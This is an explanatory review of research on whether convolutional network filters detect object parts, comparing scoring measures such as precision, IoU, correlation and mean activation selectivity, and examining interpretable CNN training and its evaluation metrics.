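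For the same reason, 7 per cent of filters can cover many parts. The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 parts in PASCAL-Part and another 29 that it doesn't label, including bicycle spokes and car grills. That makes 88 parts, or between five and six per class, with about three filters per part.

The 59 parts include 24 of the 34 with an AP above 30 per cent. Four of the ten missing parts are animals' torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower names like "belly". Another four are views of a vehicle, such as the left side of a bus, which PASCAL-Part treats as parts but people apparently don't. The last two are an aeroplane's stern and a bottle's body. Most of the ten are large regions, where a regressor can do well by guessing, so I think the annotators' verdict is better here.

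The other 35 parts that the annotators recognised have an AP of 30 per cent or less. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the human test is easier to pass because it uses only ten images per class and doesn't require a precise location. They suggest that earlier researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus found part filters so readily because they looked only at a few strong activations.

### Wheels, legs and paws

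Annotators labeled one filter "wheel" for cars, "leg" for cows and "paw" for cats. It therefore counts as a part filter for all three classes, and someone who had seen only the cars would have called it a wheel filter. AP would not reveal the problem either, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured AP for car wheels only on crops of cars, where a response to a cow's leg could never count as a false alarm. Their scores test only whether a filter distinguishes wheels from the rest of the car.

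Other filters respond to only one kind of part. One responds to the wheels of cars, bicycles and buses, and filters that respond to grass usually do so regardless of which animal is standing on it.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent filter may respond to several kinds of thing at once, which would make it polysemantic, or to a single more abstract pattern that people haven't noticed. For example, a filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws may be detecting the place where an object touches the ground. If so, it should also respond to the feet of chairs and tables, but not to the wheels of a car lying on its roof. A filter for three unrelated parts should respond to the overturned car's wheels but not to the feet of the furniture. Until someone makes this comparison, a filter may be called polysemantic only because the annotators had no word for the pattern it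 detects.

### Which filters affect the output?

To find out which filters the network relies on, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter's feature map to zero and measured the average drop in the correct class's score over all images of that class. They called a filter discriminative for a class if the drop was more than two standard deviations, calculated over all 256 filters. On average, nine filters per class met this condition.

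Nine discriminative filters is not many more than noise would produce. If the changes in score followed a bell curve around zero, about six of the 256 filters would exceed two standard deviations. Removing the filters together gives better evidence. The average class score, 69.2 with all filters in place, fell by 48.6 when the experimenters removed the class's discriminative filters (about nine), but only by 28.8 when they removed the other 247 instead.

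In the human experiment, 40 per cent of the discriminative filters matched a semantic part, compared with 7 per cent of all filters. Another 30 per cent of the discriminative filters matched something else, mostly a piece of a part or several parts together, 4 per cent matched background, and 18 per cent matched nothing consistent. The filters that affect the output most are therefore much more likely than others to look like part filters.

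They are still a minority of the part filters, about four (40 per cent of nine) of the 18 per class that match a part. Removing any one of the other 14 has no clear effect. Some of these may be duplicates, so that when one is removed another still detects the same part. The group removal doesn't settle how important the part filters are, because it removes the four together with five other filters.

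Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out object parts in the image, one at a time, and again measured how much the class score fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, windows for buses and heads for cats, while for bicycles only the wheel mattered. Parts whose removal lowered the score more also tended to have a higher AP, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers take this as support for the idea that networks learn the parts they need for recognition.

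Size is again a likely explanation. Blacking out a large part removes more of the object, and the fall in score has a correlation of 0.87 with the part's size. Since AP has a correlation of 0.7 with size, the relation between AP and the fall in score for parts of equal size is roughly

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.87 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.7^2)}} \approx 0.12.$$

This leaves very little evidence for the idea. The exceptions include bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads, which take up only about a fifth of the object but have an AP of around 60 per cent. These are better evidence than the overall correlation.

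### Other networks and newer datasets

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the AP test on several networks. The best groups in the last convolutional layer had an mAP of 23.2 per cent in an AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, close to the 24.2 per cent of the network trained further to detect objects. An AlexNet trained on scenes had 18.1 per cent, perhaps because car doors are less useful for recognising a street than for recognising a car. The deeper VGG-16 did better than AlexNet when both were trained to detect objects, but about the same when both were trained only to classify them, so depth alone doesn't seem to produce part filters.

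No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole filter-by-filter experiment on a recent network. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) also scores filters against PASCAL-Part, but it uses a different measure and merges a bird's parts into four. Research on newer networks mostly tests the representation as a whole. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) compares vision transformers on tasks such as finding image patches that show the same part. Most of the networks trained without labels did better than the one trained with labels, whose representation was more about the whole object. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) also finds information about parts in networks trained without labels, but notes that a standard vision transformer has no component dedicated to a part.

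PartImageNet would be an obvious dataset for repeating the experiment. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses it to explain a ResNet-50's classifications by the parts in the image, not to find what each filter detects. PartImageNet's labels would limit what a repeat could find. They divide a car into only a body, tyres and side mirrors, as *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out. A filter for car doors would match none of these, although doors were among the parts that mattered most to AlexNet's score for "car".

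## How the choice of score changes the verdict

AlexNet's fifth layer detects 34 of the parts in PASCAL-Part by average precision and 71 by recall. Both counts use the same filters and photographs, so the difference comes from the scores and their thresholds. Most scores used to match a filter with a concept are insensitive to some kind of error, so a filter that makes only that kind of error will get a perfect score.

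### Six scores for one filter

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images show a bird's head. A filter fires at a fixed strength on 300 of the 500 images with a head and on 100 of the others, and outputs zero on the rest. It therefore misses 200 heads and correctly outputs zero on 9,400 images.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 300/400 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 300/500 | 0.60 |
| IoU, counting images instead of pixels | 300/600 | 0.50 |
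| Accuracy, the share of images where filter and label agree | 9,700/10,000 | 0.97 |
| Correlation | See below | 0.66 |
| Mean activation index | See below | 0.97 |

Correlation measures how closely the activations and the labels rise and fall together. When both can take only two values, it is

$$\frac{300\cdot 9{,}400-100\cdot 200}{\sqrt{400\cdot 9{,}600\cdot 500\cdot 9{,}500}}\approx 0.66.$$

The mean activation index is short for class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018. It takes the class with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and compares it with the mean over all other images, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

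$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

If the filter fires with strength 1, its mean is 0.6 on images with heads and 100/9,500, or about 0.011, on the others. The index is therefore about 0.97.

Misses don't lower precision, so a filter that fired on just three heads and one other image would also have a precision of 0.75. False alarms don't lower recall, so a filter that fired on every image would have a recall of 1. When the concept is rare, neither error changes accuracy much, and a filter that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.95.

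False positives and missed heads both lower IoU and correlation, so neither score shows which error a filter makes. A filter that fires on all 500 heads and on 500 other images has an IoU of 0.50, and so does one that fires on 250 of the heads and nothing else. Their correlations are 0.69 and 0.70. Telling the two errors apart also requires precision and recall.

The mean activation index is the most misleading of the six. For a filter that is either on or off, the index depends only on the ratio of the share of heads on which the filter fires to the share of other images on which it fires. The filter that fires on three heads and one other image has the same ratio as the original filter, so its index is also 0.97, though it misses 497 heads. The index also falls slowly as false alarms increase. If the original filter fired on 1,000 images without heads instead of 100, its precision would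 drop to 0.23 but its index only to 0.70, because those 1,000 responses are divided by the 9,500 images without heads.

The index can also be far too low. Adding 5 to the filter's activation on every image doesn't change how well the filter distinguishes heads from other things. Its correlation stays at 0.66, but its index falls from 0.97 to 0.06.

### Butterfly detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several such scores on the same units. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly to test whether individual units responded selectively to any of the 1,000 classes. Their sample included 233 of the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer and about 5,000 units from the next two layers. Those two layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input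 from the whole previous layer and gives one activation per image.

The strictest standard Gale and colleagues considered requires every image of a class to activate a unit more than any image of another class. Neuroscientists call such a cell a grandmother cell, after the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Earlier research had found such units in small networks trained to remember several words at once, but Gale and colleagues found none in AlexNet.

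Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of this standard. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from outside the class does. The highest recall in AlexNet was 0.08, for a unit that responded to monarch butterflies. The same unit had a precision of 0.97 on its strongest images and a mean activation index of 0.90. A single mislabelled photograph could reduce recall at perfect precision to almost nothing, but the results were similar when Gale and colleagues allowed 5 per cent of the responses to be false alarms.

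Another butterfly unit had high precision but low recall when judged by the 60 photographs that activated it most. Of these, 59 showed monarchs, or 98 per cent, well above the 75 per cent that Zhou and colleagues had required of a detector. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the recall was only about 0.05. The unit's activation was zero on 72 of the monarchs.

Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but also brings in far more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the share of other images on which the unit fires. The best unit reached 0.91, again for monarchs, but they report that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above this threshold showed something else. Their other figures imply a slightly lower share. An informedness of 0.91 means that the unit fires on at most 9 per cent of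 the other 720,000 photographs, or about 65,000, so the share of photographs above the threshold that don't show monarchs can't be much above 98 per cent. The correction makes little difference to their argument, because monarchs are so rare in the collection that even a small false alarm rate produces many times more false alarms than hits.

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One reasonable standard they mention is that a unit should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The bird's-head filter meets this standard, with 300 hits, 200 misses and 100 false alarms. They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors.

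### Which class does the filter prefer?

The choice of score also changes which filters count as selective. Among the fifth-layer filters, the one with the highest mean activation index (0.75) had only five images of its preferred class among its top 100. The filter with the highest precision had 77 images of one class in its top 100, but an index of only 0.55. Across all the units, the correlation between precision and the index was 0.38.

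Sometimes different scores give different classes for the same unit. One unit in a fully connected layer had an index of 0.81 for "maypole" and almost the same for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan". Gale and colleagues also showed people sets of 100 images synthesised to activate a filter. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one fifth-layer filter, and the photograph that activated that filter most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

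Near-ties like the one between maypoles and chainsaws are common. In the fifth layer, the average index is 0.49 for a filter's top class and 0.46 for the runner-up. This is strong evidence that a high index does not mean a filter is selective for one class. The filter may still respond to something specific, because a good part filter would produce near-ties too.

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 classes always show wheels, that every class has the same number of photographs, and that a filter's activation is 1 on every photograph with a wheel and 0 on all others. For "school bus", one of the 40, the mean activation is 1 and the mean over the other classes is 39/999, so the index is 0.92. The other 39 classes have the same index. But only one in 40 of the filter's responses is to a school bus, so its precision for that class is 0.025. This perfect wheel filter would look like an excellent school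 bus detector if judged by the index, but a useless one if judged by precision.

Gale and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against detectors for whole classes in AlexNet, but they have little bearing on part filters, because ImageNet's class labels don't mark parts. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

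One test covered 49 filters that Network Dissection labels as bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16. In a collection of 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses, each filter was more active on average for buses than for other things. But even for the most precise filter, only 58 of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed buses. Another filter had no buses in its top 100, although its IoU of 0.11 was the highest for "bus" in its network.

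Some of these false alarms may not be errors. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts against the filter. Also, 58 buses in 100 photographs is far more than the average of 0.3 expected from a random choice. It is harder to defend calling a filter a bus detector when none of its 100 strongest responses are to photographs of buses.

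### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose between scores. Their framework, NeuronEval, writes almost every existing method in the form

$$s(a_k, c_t),$$

where $a_k$ lists the activations of unit $k$ on a set of inputs, $c_t$ lists whether concept $t$ is present in each input, and $s$ is the score that compares the two lists. A method is then a combination of four choices: the score, the source of the labels, the size of each item (such as an image or a pixel), and the collection of inputs. For example, Zhou and colleagues combined precision with workers' judgements of whole images, while Network Dissection combines IoU with existing labels for each pixel. Separating these choices makes it possible to test the score while keeping everything else fixed.

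The framework's two sanity checks start from a correct description and deliberately spoil the labels:

1. **Missing labels:** remove half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow.
2. **Extra labels:** add the label to randomly chosen inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad.

The score should fall both when labels are removed and when labels are added at random. In the bird example, removing half the labels leaves 250 labelled heads, and the filter fires on about 150 of them. Recall stays at 0.60, while precision falls to 0.38 and IoU to 0.30. If 500 labels are added at random instead, the filter fires by chance on about five of the newly labelled images, so precision rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76, while recall falls to 0.31 and IoU to 0.28.

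Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in every test. The table gives the share of real units for which it fell. (As in the example of the pets, the paper calls precision "recall", and vice versa.)

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passes |
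|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 46% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Difference between mean activations | 60% | 99% | No |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | Yes |

Three more of the 18 scores passed. They are the F1-score, which combines precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU; cosine similarity, which is related to correlation; and the area under the precision–recall curve when the labels are used to predict the unit's activity. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead calculated average precision by using the filter's activations to predict the label. That version passed on real units. On simulated units, it failed only when about half of the inputs contained the concept, so the failure hardly matters for rare parts.

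Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. When a concept appears in one image in a thousand, doubling its labels affects so few images that accuracy hardly changes. Among concepts that appeared in more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except precision could detect the extra labels. A score that works well for common concepts such as "sky" may therefore be useless for rare ones such as "beak".

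Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the mean activation index, only the difference between the two means without the division. But simple arithmetic shows that the index would fail. Take a filter that fires on every head and nothing else, so that its index is 1. If the number of labels doubles, the mean activation on labelled images drops to 0.5, but the mean on unlabelled images is still zero, and

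$$\frac{0.5-0}{0.5+0}=1.$$

The index therefore gives the same perfect score to the correct description and to one that is twice as broad.

A second experiment used units whose concept was already known, mostly output units trained to recognise one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a concept, then measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is the best possible result. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for precision. Oikarinen and colleagues think IoU loses information by reducing each activation to "on" or "off". This ordering of the scores may not hold for filters in hidden layers, which are not trained to respond to a single class.

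Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both checks is a minimum requirement for a score. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding 5 to every activation of the bird's-head filter lowers its cosine similarity from 0.67 to 0.25. IoU also passes both, but with Network Dissection's fixed activation threshold it can't give a high score to a filter for a large part.

The choice of images can also make a good score unreliable. Correlation failed the extra-labels check when half of the images were drawn from those that activated the unit most strongly and the other half were random. That selection includes too few images in which the concept is present but the unit is inactive, so correlation does not penalize a description that is too broad.

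### Would the label survive a different set of images?

Even a good score is only an estimate, because it depends on which images are in the collection. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat labelling a unit as a search through a list of concepts for the one with the highest similarity to the unit on the available images. They describe this as the reverse of machine learning, which starts with a human concept and searches for a network that matches it. The comparison lets them use results from learning theory about how far a score on a sample can differ from the true value.

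For several common scores, the error for every concept on the list is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of concepts and $n$ is the number of images that count towards the score. For accuracy, that means all images. For precision, it means the images on which the unit fires, for recall those that contain the concept, and for IoU those where either is true. The search could overrate the concept it chooses by $r$ and underrate the best one by $r$, so the chosen concept's true score may be up to $2r$ below the best.

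The bird's-head filter fires on 400 of the 10,000 images, so $n$ is at least 400 for the IoU of any concept. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is at most 0.12, and the chosen label's true IoU could be as much as 0.23 below that of the best label. This is a weak guarantee when the filter's measured IoU is only 0.50. For the recall of a concept that appears in just ten images, $r$ is 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is much stronger for accuracy, where $2r$ is below 0.05. Accuracy also needed the fewest images for a reliable estimate in simulations by Yan and colleagues, but it is a poor score to use because it failed both sanity checks.

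The guarantee assumes that the images are independent random samples. Yan and colleagues think most existing methods meet this condition, but Network Dissection computes its IoU from pixels, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. If a photograph has 10,000 head pixels, they are not independent samples, so using the pixel count as the sample size in the formula would make the result look much more certain than it is.

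Yan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its true similarity to the unit is high, and stable if different collections of images lead to the same label. To measure stability, they draw a new collection at random from the original, allowing repeats, and label the unit again. They do this 100 times and count how often each label comes up. They apply this method to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect replaces human labels with the outputs of a model trained on images and captions. In the table, ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Base is a newer convolutional network.

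| Network | Method | Runs that gave the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

For a typical ConvNeXt-Base filter, even the most common Network Dissection label appears in only about a quarter of the runs, so the label is close to arbitrary. Some of the changes may be harmless, such as a switch between "car" and "vehicle", but readers can't tell whether they are if a researcher publishes only one label.

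Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead, adding the most common ones until they cover, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They derive a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The limit is above 99 per cent if each run has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the wrong label, but only about 44 per cent if that chance is 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is clearly higher than the others. It also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original images. Resampling can measure how much a label depends on chance, but it can't detect a bias that all the samples share. For example, if most of the wheels in the collection stand on tarmac, a tarmac filter may be labelled "wheel" in every run.

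### Seventy-six per cent or seven?

Two widely different figures describe the fifth layer of AlexNet. Bau and colleagues counted 194 of its 256 filters, or 76 per cent, as interpretable, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that on average only 7 per cent matched a semantic part. Both figures come from people looking at images, not from an IoU or AP threshold, but the people had different tasks:

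| | 194 of 256 | 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Network's training | To classify scenes | To classify ImageNet photographs, then to detect 20 kinds of object |
| Question | Does this description fit? | Do the images share a concept, and is it a semantic part? |
| Concepts that count | Anything, including colours and whole objects | Semantic parts only |
| Images | The filter's top 15 overall | The filter's top 10 within one object class |
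| Threshold | Most of the images | At least seven of the ten |
| What is counted | Filters | Filters for each class, averaged over 16 classes |

The range of concepts accounts for much of the gap. Only 16 of the 194 interpretable filters were part filters, which is 6 per cent of the layer and very close to 7 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the networks and images also differed.

The gap between the two studies is still large when every kind of concept is counted. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators found a consistent concept, whether a part, a background or something else, for 20 per cent of filters in an average class, far below the other study's 76 per cent. The task may explain some of the gap, because it is easier to agree with someone else's description than to find a common theme from scratch. But the choice of images could account for all of it.

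If all 256 filters in a layer responded only to the heads of cats, dogs and horses, the first method would count every filter as interpretable. Under the second method, each filter would pass for only three of the 16 classes, so the average would be 19 per cent.

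## Training filters to respond to one part

The filters discussed so far came from networks trained only to do a task, and researchers tested them afterwards. Researchers can also define a part filter first and train the network's filters to meet that definition. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this by adding a second loss for each filter in the last convolutional layers. Their interpretable CNN (ICNN) learns from the same photographs and class labels as an ordinary network, without any labelled parts, so the loss can depend only on a filter's feature maps and the class of each photograph. It favours filters whose feature map has one peak in photographs of a single class and is empty in photographs of every other class.

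### Templates and the mask

For a feature map with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, ICNN has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position that the part might occupy. A template is also a grid of $n$ by $n$ values. Its value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$t_{ij}=\tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{d_{ij}}{n},\,-1\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps along rows and columns from the template's centre, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is 4. A single negative template, with the value $-\tau$ everywhere, stands for photographs without the part.

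In a map of 13 by 13 activations, as in AlexNet's fifth layer, a positive template has positive values up to three steps from its centre and negative values beyond that. The positive values form a diamond covering 25 of the 169 positions.

Whenever the network processes a photograph, it finds the filter's strongest activation and multiplies the feature map by the template centred there. It then replaces negative results with zero. This is the mask. Here is one row of a map with $n=8$, leaving out the constant $\tau$:

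| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Template | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| After the mask | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peak at position 7 never reaches the later layers. The network applies a positive template to every photograph, even one without the part, because a new photograph's class is unknown until the network classifies it. The network uses the negative template only in the loss.

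### From templates to a loss

To measure how well a feature map $x$ fits a template $T$, Zhang and colleagues multiply them position by position and add up the products. The row above scores $1+6+1-4=4$ with its own template, and would score 8 without the second peak. With the negative template it scores −14, while an empty row would score 0. They turn these scores into probabilities,

$$p(x\mid T)=\frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij}x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big),$$

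where $Z_T$ makes the probabilities of all the training maps add up to 1. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the feature maps and the templates:

$$\text{Loss}=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high when a feature map leaves little doubt about which template it fits. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, all $n^2+1$ templates are equally likely before one looks at the map.

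The doubt that remains after one has looked has two sources, and the loss splits accordingly:

$$\text{Loss}=-H(\mathbf{T})+H(\mathbf{T}'\mid\mathbf{X})+\sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+,x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+\mid X=x).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(\mathbf{T})$ is a constant. $H(\mathbf{T}'\mid\mathbf{X})$ is the uncertainty about whether the map fits the negative template or any of the positive ones, which Zhang and colleagues treat as uncertainty about whether the photograph belongs to the filter's class. The final sum is the uncertainty about where the part is, given that it is present.

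If a map fits the negative template with probability 1/2 and each of two positions with probability 1/4, the total uncertainty is 1.5 bits, with 1 bit about whether the part is there and half a bit about its position. If the photograph certainly contains the part and the map has two equal peaks, the uncertainty is 1 bit, all about position. A map with one clear peak has almost no uncertainty.

During training, the algorithm assigns each filter to the class whose photographs activate it most. It pushes the filter's feature map towards the template centred on the map's peak for photographs of that class, and towards the negative template for all others. Training therefore strengthens the preference the filter already has, without anyone choosing which part it responds to.

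But the loss does not depend on what the photograph shows at the peak. A filter that fired once per photograph, on the head of one horse and the hoof of the next, could have the same loss as one that always fired on the head. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the extended version of the paper, claims that the loss makes a single part trigger the filter across images, but the derivation shows only that the loss favours one class and one place per image. If a filter responds to the same part in different images, it must be because the filter applies the same weights to every image and the classification loss favours filters that detect something useful. Both make such consistency likely, but it has to be measured.

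### Wheels, legs and pairs of eyes

ICNN's design assumes that each photograph contains one object, that different classes don't share parts, and that a part occurs in only one place. Zhang and colleagues treat repetition as a sign of texture, but this rule of thumb fails for repeated parts such as a bus's windows.

The ICNN experiments covered only animals, and the method's assumptions don't fit parts such as wheels. A car seen from the side has two wheels that look alike. If a filter responds equally to both, the loss penalises the second peak, so training pushes the filter to prefer one wheel, perhaps by also responding to the headlight beside it. The loss also assumes that each filter's part belongs to a single class, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter in AlexNet that responds to the wheels of cars, bicycles and buses. That filter matches what people mean by "wheel" better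 than one for car wheels alone, but ICNN's loss would push it towards one of the three classes.

Legs are difficult for the same reason, and they also move. Whether a horse's front and hind legs both get through the mask depends on how far apart they are in the photograph.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the left and right eyes may get separate filters because their surroundings are mirror images. One filter could respond to an eye with a nose to its right and another to an eye with a nose to its left. Whether the two eyes compete depends on the size of the face in the image. In a 13-by-13 map, two eyes in the same row and up to three steps apart can both pass the mask, so a filter for eyes in general would work on an image of a whole cat but not on a close-up of its face.

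A filter that seems to represent a part may also be detecting a texture. A filter that detects a horse's coat may respond all over the flank, but the mask limits this response to a diamond around the strongest point. In the extended paper, the researchers named the filters of networks trained to recognise one animal each. "Torso" was the most common name for five of the six animals, and they gave it to 75 per cent of the filters for horses. The exception was cats, where 56 per cent of the filters were for eyes and 33 per cent for the nose and mouth. A horse's torso is a large area of fairly uniform coat, so some of the filters named "torso" may be detecting the coat's texture.

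However, ICNN does not require a part to have a name. According to the extended paper, most of its filters may respond to regions such as the head and neck together, or where the tail joins the torso. This is reasonable, since the network is not trained on the names people use for parts. But researchers then need a way to test for parts that have no labels in any dataset.

### Measuring the trained filters

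Zhang and colleagues used two measures. The first, part interpretability, starts with the top 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations, as Network Dissection does. They turn these activations into a region of each photograph and compute its IoU with every labelled part. The region matches a part if the IoU is above 0.2. For each part, they take the photographs that contain it and calculate the share in which the filter's region matches it. The filter's score is the highest of these shares. A filter that matches the head in 80 of 100 photographs with heads, and matches every other part less often, scores 0.8.

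The other measure, location instability, needs only landmarks. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, the distance between its peak and the head should be similar in every photograph. The instability of filter $f$ relative to landmark $k$ is the standard deviation of that distance, divided by the diagonal of the image:

$$D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\left[\frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_k-\mathbf{p}_f\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right]}.$$

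Here $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the landmark's position, $\mathbf{p}_f$ is the centre of the receptive field of the filter's strongest activation, and $w$ and $h$ are the image's width and height. If the image diagonal is 300 pixels, and the peak is 60 pixels from the head in half of the photographs and 90 pixels in the other half, the relative distances are 0.2 and 0.3 and the instability is 0.05. Zhang and colleagues averaged the instability over several landmarks, using the 100 photographs with the strongest responses.

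Location instability can identify a filter for half a head, even though that filter would match the label "head" poorly. It also doesn't depend on an estimate of the receptive field's size. But it works only for animals whose parts stay roughly the same distance apart. The extended paper gives the snake as a counterexample, because the distance between its head and tail changes whenever it moves.

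The table shows the averages for networks trained on PASCAL-Part to tell one kind of animal from other images. VGG-M and VGG-S are shallower than VGG-16.

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary → ICNN | Location instability, ordinary → ICNN | Accuracy, ordinary → ICNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40% → 93.93% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82% → 94.17% |
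| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74% → 95.47% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66% → 95.39% |

Both measures improved for all four networks, but accuracy fell. For VGG-16, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.34 to 4.61 per cent.

The ICNNs were more accurate than the ordinary networks at distinguishing all six animals in the dataset. With the usual loss for choosing one class out of several, accuracy rose from 89.71 to 91.60 per cent for VGG-16 and from 78.15 to 86.13 per cent for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving the filters clear roles early on makes the rest of training easier. The improvement could also have come from the ICNNs' extra convolutional layer, or from the filter loss, which uses the class labels to specialise each filter in one class and so helps the network tell classes apart.

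The advantage may not hold when a network has to distinguish many classes. The extended paper says that each class gets only a few filters when many classes share them. With 512 filters and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be about half a filter per class.

### How the measures favour the design

An IoU of 0.2 is a stricter cut-off than Network Dissection's 0.04, but Zhang and colleagues also made the parts larger. They merged a bird's wings and neck into its torso, and its beak and eyes into its head, which left four parts. If the torso fills 40 per cent of the crop, a region covering the entire crop would have an IoU of 0.4 and count as a match. A smaller region placed at random would have its centre on the torso in 40 per cent of the photographs. A score of 0.35, about what the filters of an ordinary AlexNet get, may therefore be little better than chance.

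The activation threshold favours filters with one peak per photograph. It keeps the top 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations, which in a map of 169 positions is an average of 0.85 per photograph. If an ordinary filter has five of these activations in every photograph where it has any, it has a region in only 17 per cent of photographs and cannot match a part in the rest. A filter with only one strong activation per photograph has a region in up to 85 per cent. Some of the improvement could therefore come from spreading the same number of activations over more photographs. The figures depend on which photographs are used to set the threshold, but any filter with several peaks is at a disadvantage.

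Zhang and colleagues also measured ICNN's filters after the mask had removed stray responses, a step that ordinary networks lack. In the extended paper, they examined how much the filters themselves had changed by calculating the share of a filter's activation that lies inside the mask's positive area before the network applies the mask. In VGG-16 this share was 37 per cent with the mask alone and 57 per cent with the mask and the filter loss. The loss clearly made the responses more concentrated, but 43 per cent of the activation still lay outside that area, which a researcher who looks only at the masked maps will miss.

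Location instability has a different weakness. All points on a circle around the head are equally far from it, so a filter could respond to the shoulder in one photograph and the background in another without any change in distance. Using several landmarks does not always solve this, because the head, neck and torso of a standing animal often lie roughly along a line, and a point above that line is about as far from all three as its mirror image below.

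A filter can also get a low score without responding to the animal at all. Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs to fit the animals. Imagine a filter whose peak is always at the centre of a square crop, whatever the photograph shows, and a head that is equally likely to be anywhere. The distance between them has a standard deviation of 0.142 times the width of the crop. The diagonal is 1.414 times the width, so the instability is

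$$\frac{0.142}{1.414}\approx 0.10.$$

The ICNNs scored between 0.088 and 0.096. Heads in real crops are less randomly placed than in this example, so the useless filter would probably score below 0.10. One needs to compare a low score with that of such a filter before treating it as evidence of a part.

Because ICNN adds a convolutional layer, the extended paper also reports results for ordinary networks with an extra ordinary layer. On the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, this layer alone reduced VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and ICNN reduced it to 0.076. The extra layer therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on CUB-200-2011, compared with about a third on PASCAL-Part.

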